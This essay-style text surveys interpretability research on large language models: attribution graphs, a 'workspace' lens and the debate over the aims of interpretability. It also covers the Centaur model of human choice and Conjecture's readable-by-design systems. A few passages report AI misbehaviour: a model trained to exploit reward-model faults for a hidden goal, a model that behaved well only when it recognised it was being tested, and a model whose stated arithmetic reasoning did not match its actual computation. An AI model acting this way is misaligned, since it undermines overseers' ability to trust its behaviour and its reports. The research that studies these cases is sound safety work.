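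### Why single neurons are hard to read

The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads from this list and adds to it. *Attention* layers copy information from one token's list to another's. The layers of neurons between them work on each token separately.

A typical neuron in a large language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by studying its neurons one at a time. Researchers suspect that this is partly because of *superposition*, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

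A model with only two numbers could represent three concepts in this way. It could use (1, 0) for the first, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third, which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first number is used for all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But a later layer can test for the first concept by multiplying the model's current two numbers by 1 and 0 respectively and adding the products. The sum is 1 if only the first concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is. Superposition becomes less reliable when several concepts are present at once. If the second and third are both present, their numbers add up to (−1, 0), and the test for each gives 0.5 instead of 1.

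### Learning a dictionary of features

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to copy what the model's neurons do, using parts that are easier to label. They call these parts *features*. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's list passes a threshold, and it can then affect the output of its own layer and every later one. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

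penalty = Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ tanh(c·w·a)

In the first sum, y stands for the outputs of the real neurons and ŷ for the features' copies of them, so worse copies increase the penalty. In the second, a is how active a feature is and w is the overall size of the weights through which it affects the model. The researchers choose λ and c. Because tanh never exceeds 1, each feature adds at most λ, and the second sum works roughly like a penalty for every active feature. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

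The researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text in which it is most active. One feature might respond to the word "digital" and another to mentions of Texas law and government.

The dictionary makes the model easier to read, but not shorter. Each feature needs one set of weights to read from a token's list and another for every layer it can affect. If the list had 4,000 numbers, 30 million features would need 120 billion weights just to read from it. The model is easier to read because a person can ignore nearly all of the features on any one occasion. But features affect one another, so someone who has looked up the active ones still has to find out how they combine.

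### Tracing one answer

To explain an output, Ameisen and colleagues rerun the model on the same prompt with features in place of its neurons. The features are imperfect copies, so the researchers add *error terms* that make up the exact difference. They also make the attention layers move information between tokens just as they did in the original run. The effect of one active feature on another is then a simple product:

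effect of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these effects. Its points are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each point contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the points that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand.

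Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The graph suggests that Haiku both worked out that Dallas is in Texas and used a memorised link between the two cities. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

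The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model names something that is not a capital |
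| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. With these results, they understand the model in the sense that matters for the argument, but only for how it processes one sentence.

### Addition without carrying

Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 is less familiar. Some features estimate the sum at about 92. Others detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence, but people can't rely on it to describe the computation that produced the answer.

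The researchers' explanation is also imperfect. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that are not about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Similarly, when the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it uses many of the same features to find the opposite and separate ones to select the language.

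Shared parts like these are some evidence against the compression premise, because describing one part helps to explain many behaviours. But the addition looks more like a kludge. It combines several rough methods, none of which gives the full answer alone, whereas schoolchildren need only one method.

### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and said that even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. If "a few" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours, and a full-time researcher would produce fewer than 200 a year. AI systems may be able to speed this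 up, but people would still have to understand the explanations.

The features do not fully reproduce what the neurons do. The largest dictionary for Haiku had an average error of 21.7 percent on a standard measure. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with features, without correcting the errors. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The error terms in a graph have no known meaning or cause. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for a program to find passwords. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

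The graphs also do not show why attention layers move one piece of information and not another. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the label "(B)", which was active on the correct option. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Even the labels may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a number of the addition features when they relied only on examples of text. They could correct these labels because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they could test a feature on all of them. There is no such check for a feature that seems to respond to harmful requests, for example. Some features are also narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but no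 single feature was active for all twelve.

The substitute may also produce the right output by the wrong steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the substitute and the original network, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers. Predictions about nearby features are therefore more trustworthy than those about distant ones.

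These problems all arise in explaining single prompts. A general account of the model would have to describe how its features interact in every context, and 30 million features form about 4.5 × 10^14 pairs. Many pairs have strong connections that never affect behaviour because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the general connections hard to understand. They did better with addition, where they could consider only the features active on at least a few of the sums.

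Outsiders cannot check the results for Haiku directly, because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters. But in May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of models whose parameters are public, so other researchers can test the method on those models.

### The part a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a way to read some of a model's activity without labelling millions of features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for internal states that make a model more likely to use particular words, immediately or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

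Let h be a token's list of numbers at some layer, and h_final the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in each number in h would change each number in h_final, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They call this average the *Jacobian lens*. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual last step for turning numbers into words gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those h would tend to make the model produce across many contexts. Averaging matters because a result from one prompt would mix this general tendency with whatever the model was doing at that moment.

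For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the same kind of swap changed the answer as expected in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

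They then tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation. If they do, replacing "France" with "China", for example, should make the model give China's capital, language and continent. They tried this with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

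About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. The model nevertheless seems to rely heavily on them when a task requires an intermediate step. The researchers separated the representation of an intermediate concept, such as China, into the part the lens can read and the much larger remainder. Replacing the readable part with that of another concept changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the change from spreading to the readable part.

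Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part a *workspace*, after a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when many specialised processes in the brain can access it. They don't claim that the model has subjective experiences, and they acknowledge that it lacks the feedback loops the theory describes in brains.

Much of what the model does doesn't seem to depend on the workspace. While the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers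 asked a question that required the length of a line.

A person can read a list of 25 words, so the workspace is the most promising sign so far of a short description inside a large model. But the list gives intermediate results without the steps between them. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A reader could see the order of the calculation, but not how the model multiplies.

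Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has directions only for concepts named by a single token. It also produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and they can't rule out that it misses readable content there. They found that the workspace is needed for flexible tasks but not for automatic ones, and suggest that people could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the workspace. The finding would then be true by definition. The test with the Spanish passage is more convincing because it compares particular tasks and doesn't depend on that definition.

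Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, and that some of the changes were responses to them. Their involvement probably improved the experiments, but it doesn't replace replication by other laboratories. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the results show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

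### The dispute over aims

Neel Nanda, who explained how a small network adds on a clock, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse features, but the approximation errors showed no sign of going away. They had also expected classifiers built from these features to be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

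The team now prefers to choose a practical problem and use the simplest method that helps. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's existing tests, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers were thus able to discover that the original result was misleading while understanding very little of the model.

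Nanda and his team treat the compression premise as true for practical purposes because they consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, though they allow that more time and investment might make it possible. But they deny that people need a complete explanation to make good use of interpretability. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda thinks it would help to detect 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, if people also used other techniques. This might be good enough for monitoring, but it would often fail as an explanation. If an explanation depended on ten concepts, and researchers had an independent 90 percent chance of detecting each, they would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

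Some critics think this approach gives up too much. One reply to the DeepMind team's post argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that methods for studying a model's internals must now compete on practical tasks with methods that don't examine them. The methods that perform best may not produce the most understanding. The team replies that a task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a hidden goal that others have trained into a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. This answers the objection for prediction, but a method could predict well and still explain little.

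In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025, Leo Gao defended the older aim of understanding networks fully. He argues that knowing a model's mechanisms can help researchers choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. His position requires the compression premise to be false for at least some capable networks. He bases his optimism partly on networks trained to have few connections.

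Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take nearly the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a very large model's mechanisms may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. Their argument is close to the one about a mind's program and uses all three premises. But they think people can still study models from the top down, through patterns in their overall activity. If that produced a short description from which a model's behaviour followed, the compression premise would be false, so they can accept the premise only for descriptions of mechanisms. Replying to the DeepMind team, Hendrycks called the disappointing results "entirely foreseeable". The results fit his view, but they also fit the view that researchers are still using poor methods.

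Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried mainly that AI systems might become extremely powerful before anyone understood them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he called for much more research. He accepted that people did not understand current models but thought they could learn to. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's faults. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how the patient thinks, so Amodei has to deny the compression premise only for a model's faults, not for the whole model. Those faults must have signs that people can recognise.

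### From one behaviour to the next

One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases shows how far explaining some of a model's behaviours can help with others. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploited known faults in the programs that score answers during training, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these faults. It was active in all 100 conversations they tested, but in only one when they removed the conversational format from the same messages.

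Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add a verse about its own poem from about 48 percent to 12 percent. The model had also ended 42 percent of its answers about law schools by saying that people should call the emergency services if they see a crime, and suppressing the features reduced that to 6 percent. So the same features helped to explain two behaviours that look unrelated.

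The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. According to the graph, the features mainly responsible in the first two cases had only a weak effect here, although suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". Training had also created stronger connections to "chocolate" from ordinary features for recipes, and these did not depend on the hidden goal. Someone who applied the earlier explanation to this case would therefore have predicted the result of the experiment correctly but missed most of the reason for the behaviour.

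Researchers can explain some of what a large language model does, and sometimes predict how a change inside it will affect its answer. They can't combine these explanations into a description that would let them predict the model's behaviour in new cases. They usually have to run the model to find out how it will respond to an unfamiliar prompt, and they may then need several hours to work out why it gave that response.

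## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a large language model that researchers trained further to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. An ordinary language model learns only to continue text, so any similarity to human thinking is a by-product. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur as able to simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur is probably the closest thing so far to a general simulation of human cognition, but it is far from simulating a whole mind, because it takes only text as input and most of its training data concern learning and decision-making.

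### Training on experiments

The data come from Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote the experiments as text by hand. Each participant's session became one document, with the instructions first and then, in order, everything the person saw, chose and received.

They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters that Meta had released for others to use. They left all of these parameters alone and added a small number of new ones, using a method called quantized low-rank adaptation, or QLoRA. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers X by a table of parameters W. QLoRA adds a correction to the result:

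Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million parameters. In Centaur, L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so together they would contain 128,000 parameters for a W of that size. Centaur adds about 105 million parameters in total, 0.15 percent of the number in Llama. Training adjusted only these new parameters and scored the model only on the participants' responses. Training took about five days on a single processor.

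Centaur is therefore mostly Llama, and explaining it in terms of its parts poses the same difficulties as explaining other large language models. Binz and colleagues suggested studying its internals with the methods researchers use on those models, but left this for later work.

### Held-out people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, the model read everything from earlier in the session and assigned a probability to each possible response. Its loss was −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the person's response, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The researchers compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 specialised cognitive and statistical models, such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles.

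| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments.

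The other tests went beyond the training data. One took a Psych-101 task about spaceships that travel to other planets for treasure and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another was a gambling task with three options, while Psych-101 only had versions with two options or more than three. The logic questions tested a kind of reasoning that Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama on each of these tests.

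The comparison with the specialised models is less impressive than it looks. Guessing at random among three options gives a loss of 1.10, so the specialised model was hardly better than guessing. Its parameters came from the two-option task and transferred badly. In the main test, Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to each new person by reading their earlier choices. Researchers usually fit specialised models to one person at a time, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

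### From ten errors to a readable model

Binz and colleagues gave an example of how accurate predictions, which do not explain anything by themselves, can help people find an explanation. They used an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad.

The original study considered three strategies. A person might add up the ratings with more weight for better experts, count the good ratings equally, or follow the best expert who rated the products differently. Binz and colleagues gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions combined the last two strategies, with people choosing the product with more good ratings and following the best expert if there was a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, and it fitted the choices better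 than any of the original three.

They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower values are better. The combined rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so there was still something predictable in the choices that the rule missed.

To find it, Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices on which Centaur did best compared with the rule. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, but a better expert had liked it. This suggested that people do not keep the best expert's opinion only for ties. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

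score = σ × (expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

A good rating adds 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 to the expert score, depending on which expert gave it, so the best expert outweighs the other three combined. The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much a person relies on the experts' ranking, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the product with the higher score.

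Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, while the two worst experts like product B. Product A scores 1 whatever σ is. Product B has an expert score of 0.375 and two good ratings, so it scores 2 − 1.625σ. People will therefore tend to choose A if their σ is above about 0.62 and B if it is below, whereas the old rule always favoured B.

On this task, the new model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, although it uses only two numbers per person and Centaur has 70 billion parameters. Anyone can calculate the new model's prediction for a new pair of products by hand.

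Centaur helped because a simple model's errors are hard to interpret. When a person makes a choice the model did not predict, they may have had a reason or may have pressed the wrong key. If a more powerful model could have predicted the choice, the choice probably was not an accident. Psychologists already had a method based on this idea, called scientific regret minimization, but they normally needed a very large dataset from the same experiment to train the more powerful model. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

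Binz and colleagues seem to have scored the final model on the same participants whose choices they had used to devise it, so it needed a test on other people. A psychologist might also have thought of a weighted average without Centaur, because this is a fairly small change to the rule.

The new model also describes people rather than Centaur. The researchers learned something about how people weigh ratings but nothing about how Centaur predicts those choices, which they did not need to know.

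### Predicting a choice and playing a whole game

Namazova and colleagues objected that a model can predict people's next choices well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand slot machine fifty times and then, when the right-hand one starts paying better, chooses that fifty times. A rule that predicts each choice will be the same as the previous one will be correct for 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it will never switch machines.

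Binz and colleagues had run some tests of this second kind, in which Centaur received its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In the *horizon task*, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has either one free choice or six. Exploring the less familiar machine makes more sense with six, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did.

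Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and got different results. Centaur's choices did not differ between short and long games the way people's do, or improve over a long game as people's do. Centaur could earn average rewards similar to people's while choosing differently, but the two groups' findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

In another of their tests, one slot machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after fifty rounds the odds were the other way round. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched at all. Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched in a more natural way. However, the standard of comparison here was a simple learning formula and not a group of people. After each reward r, the formula changes the value V of the chosen machine to

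V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. Real people might switch more slowly than the formula does.

The third test used data from people and a task outside Psych-101. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out the current rule, which changes without warning. Centaur kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones more often than people did. A specialised model with four parameters predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

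These failures matter to anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants. They are also relevant to Cherniak's worry about verification, because a model that has passed thousands of one-step tests may still fail over a whole session.

### Taking away the instructions

Two groups tested whether Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat specialised models when they removed the task but kept the history of choices. In some other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when they removed the history. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

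In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and changed their text in three ways.

| Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the instructions but keep the record of the session | Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks |
| Replace the instructions with an order always to answer J | Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks |
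| Remove everything except the keys the person pressed | Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks |

Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. The first two results are weak evidence for this. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, and the record lists each tree's leafiness, the key the person pressed and the points they won or missed. A careful reader could work out the task from that record. The result from the order to answer J is also weak evidence, because the person in the record has been pressing other keys. A good predictor should predict that they will keep doing so, regardless of the instructions.

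The third result is more damaging, because if a list of key presses is enough to beat a specialised model on two tasks, part of Centaur's lead there probably comes from predicting people's habits, such as repeating or alternating keys. People do have such habits, but most of the experiments were not about them, and specialised models that left them out were at a disadvantage. But Centaur does make some use of the rest of the text, since it predicted significantly better with the original version of every task than with any of the changed ones.

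### Superhuman memory

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and therefore behaves absurdly outside the usual experiments. According to a *Science* report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and that they could get it to respond in one millisecond.

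These are rare cases that people can explain from the way the program works. A language model does not have to remember the digits, because they are still in its input and its attention layers can copy them. Its reaction times do not measure anything it does, because Centaur predicts them as it would any other piece of text. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that some documents in Psych-101 give the time a person took, and that Centaur is predicting this number.

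Binz and colleagues had tested response times in another way. People usually take longer to choose when several responses are about equally likely, so the researchers used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people had taken. Centaur's uncertainty predicted these times better than that of Llama or the specialised models. It may therefore partly reflect which choices people find hard, even though the response times Centaur generates can be impossible.

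Orr and colleagues add that Centaur and people are never compared quite directly. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a button quickly for one of them, while Centaur read sentences saying which colour had appeared. Nobody has given people the written version to see whether they behave the same way.

### Prediction and theory

Bowers and colleagues' deeper objection is that even a version of Centaur with human limits might not explain anything. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock but works in a completely different way.

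Orr and colleagues ask what Centaur rules out. Every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering an event better as time passes, or remembering long lists of words more easily than short ones. If people behaved this way, the theories would be wrong. But someone could train a network like Centaur on data from such people, and it would probably learn to predict them just as well. Centaur's success therefore does little to explain why human memory is the way it is, and if it had failed, nobody would have known which idea about the mind to give up.

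They also criticise the model's size relative to the data, but get the figures wrong. They claim that Centaur contains 14 million times as much information as the choices it learned from. Their own assumptions, 70 billion parameters of 16 bits and 10 million choices of 5 bits, give a ratio of about 22,000. Training also adjusted only the 105 million new parameters, or about ten for each choice. That is still a lot, but Centaur's success with new participants shows that it did more than memorise the data.

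Binz and colleagues might accept much of this. They call Centaur a step towards a theory and say that the next task is to turn it into one. Orr and colleagues note that an earlier draft claimed more, and they doubt that Centaur can lead to a theory, because it contains no account of mechanisms such as memory or attention. The product ratings example suggests an indirect route, in which people develop the theory by using Centaur's predictions to improve a model they can read.

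### A search for theories on simulated people

Some of Centaur's makers and one of its critics have since tested this route on a larger scale. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of the psychologists and Centaur in place of the participants. The task was again to choose between two products, but the ratings were now numbers instead of just good or bad.

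The search began with two theories from the literature: that people follow the best source of information that distinguishes between the products, and that they count how many ratings favour each product. In each of 25 rounds, one language model designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, Centaur supplied the responses, and another language model judged which theory had done better. The program then rewrote the worse theory or replaced it with a new one.

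Jagadish and colleagues tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people, none of which had been used in the search. They compared the proportion of people who chose each product with the proportion each theory predicted.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Counting favourable ratings | 0.161 | 40 |
| Following the best source | 0.110 | 33 |
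| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
| Theories found by running the search on people | 0.018 | 13 |

The theories from the last row had an advantage, because the program had developed them from these same ten experiments.

The best theory found with Centaur is fairly easy to state. A person compares the products' ratings in order of reliability and stops if the difference on one rating is large enough relative to the other differences. If none is, the person adds up all the ratings, giving more weight to the reliable ones. This theory proposes a mechanism, which Orr and colleagues had asked for, but good predictions alone cannot show that people follow these steps.

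Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur is unlike people in some respects, and cite the critics' experiments. They argue that a search for theories can tolerate this. To choose between two theories, Centaur only has to be right about the cases where their predictions differ, so it can be wrong about much else. They admit that its errors could still lead the search to a theory of Centaur instead of a theory of people, and that the program can't detect when this happens, so an experiment with people is needed to reveal it.

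The reply is persuasive for this task, but the task was favourable to Centaur. Psych-101 includes a simpler version of it. Participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the problems with changing rules and sequences of choices could not arise. Jagadish and colleagues ran the search only once. They recommend switching to human participants when the experiments move too far from Centaur's training or the theories become too similar.

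### Sullivan's missing link

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on how much we can understand from a model is a lack of evidence connecting it to the thing it is supposed to represent, not its complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, explains that Sullivan compares machine-learning models with the toy models that scientists use. Until the link is well supported, such a model shows only how something could happen. For example, the wiring of Braitenberg's cart is completely transparent and shows how an animal could charge at a lamp, but it is no evidence that any animal is wired like that.

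There is good evidence that Centaur's predictions match people's next choices in experiments like those in Psych-101. The evidence that they match what people do over whole sessions or in unfamiliar tasks is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their decisions.

Binz and colleagues did offer some evidence that Centaur works like the brain. They used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people doing a task, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. But they fitted a separate formula for each person and each region of the brain. Orr and colleagues reply that Centaur and the brain must both contain information about the task, so we should expect some correlation between them even if they work quite differently.

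Someone who could explain every parameter in Centaur would therefore know how a program can predict human choices, but not how people make them. Sullivan seems to be right that opacity is not the main obstacle for psychologists who want to learn about the mind through Centaur. The larger obstacle seems to be the weak link between Centaur and the mind, which the readable models avoid because researchers can test them directly on people.

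Her view does not help anyone who wants to understand the program itself. A program that simulates the human mind would, by definition, behave as people do, so the first link would be as strong as possible. But its makers might still be unable to explain how its parts produce its answers.

However, if they kept finding short models of the program's behaviour, and the models fitted together, they would have a compact description of what it does. The compression premise would then be false, even if they still didn't understand most of the program's parts. Both examples so far involve people choosing between two products based on a few ratings, and nobody has yet shown that the short models for different tasks would combine into anything more than a long list.

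## Programs designed to be understood

The work on Centaur produced readable models of people's choices, but Centaur itself is still as hard to explain as before. Engineers who want to understand their program could instead design it to be understandable from the start, and accept somewhat worse performance.

### Reasoning in readable steps

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022, announced a design of this kind in February 2023. Its *Cognitive Emulation* proposed AI systems that would be good at tasks such as chess for the same reasons people are. Despite the name, the systems would copy the steps of human reasoning rather than the brain. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step, as long as nothing unexpected happened in the background.

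Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody knows how. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from certain memory errors except in sections they mark as "unsafe". A programmer looking for such an error therefore knows to check those sections first.

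By this standard, a brain emulation is nearly all Magic. Conjecture accepted that people might trust an emulation because they trusted the scanning process, but it wanted a program that people could trust because they understood it. It also hoped that engineers who understood the parts could predict what the whole system would be unable to do.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed that engineers split a task into explicit steps, train models for specific purposes, use language models sparingly and keep a person involved. In a system that answers complaints from a shop's customers, for example, one step might pick out what the customer wants, another look up the order, another apply the shop's refund rules, and the last write the reply. If a customer got a refund by mistake, someone could read the result of each step and find the one that went wrong.

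But if a language model carried out that step, they still wouldn't know why it went wrong. The design makes the connections between steps readable, but not necessarily what happens inside each step. Conjecture acknowledged that a lot of human intuition would also count as Magic. Cyc's builders could write down roughly the steps that people can state in words, and trained networks would presumably have to supply the rest. A program that simulates a mind this way might therefore be readable only in outline.

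Conjecture released much less than it had proposed. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out five phases of work, ending with Cognitive Emulation. The products they described belonged to the first two phases. They were Tactics, a website for building and running small programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing such programs, which they described as an early proof of concept. One sample program was a single line that prompted a language model for a random fluffy mammal. Conjecture also published instructions for using Tactics to make a text game and a copy of the online game Infinite Craft. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had done a fair amount of work on Cognitive Emulation itself, but they postponed their account of human cognition. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to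 an end.

The roadmap contains a useful example of how readable parts can add up to a mess. One of its inspirations was Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 learned to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that later programs could reuse. A person can read any of these programs. Some had sensible names, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but the collection came to include "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour thought that better engineering could prevent this. The way the collection grew looks much like the growth by patching that Weizenbaum described, with a language model in place of the hurried programmer.

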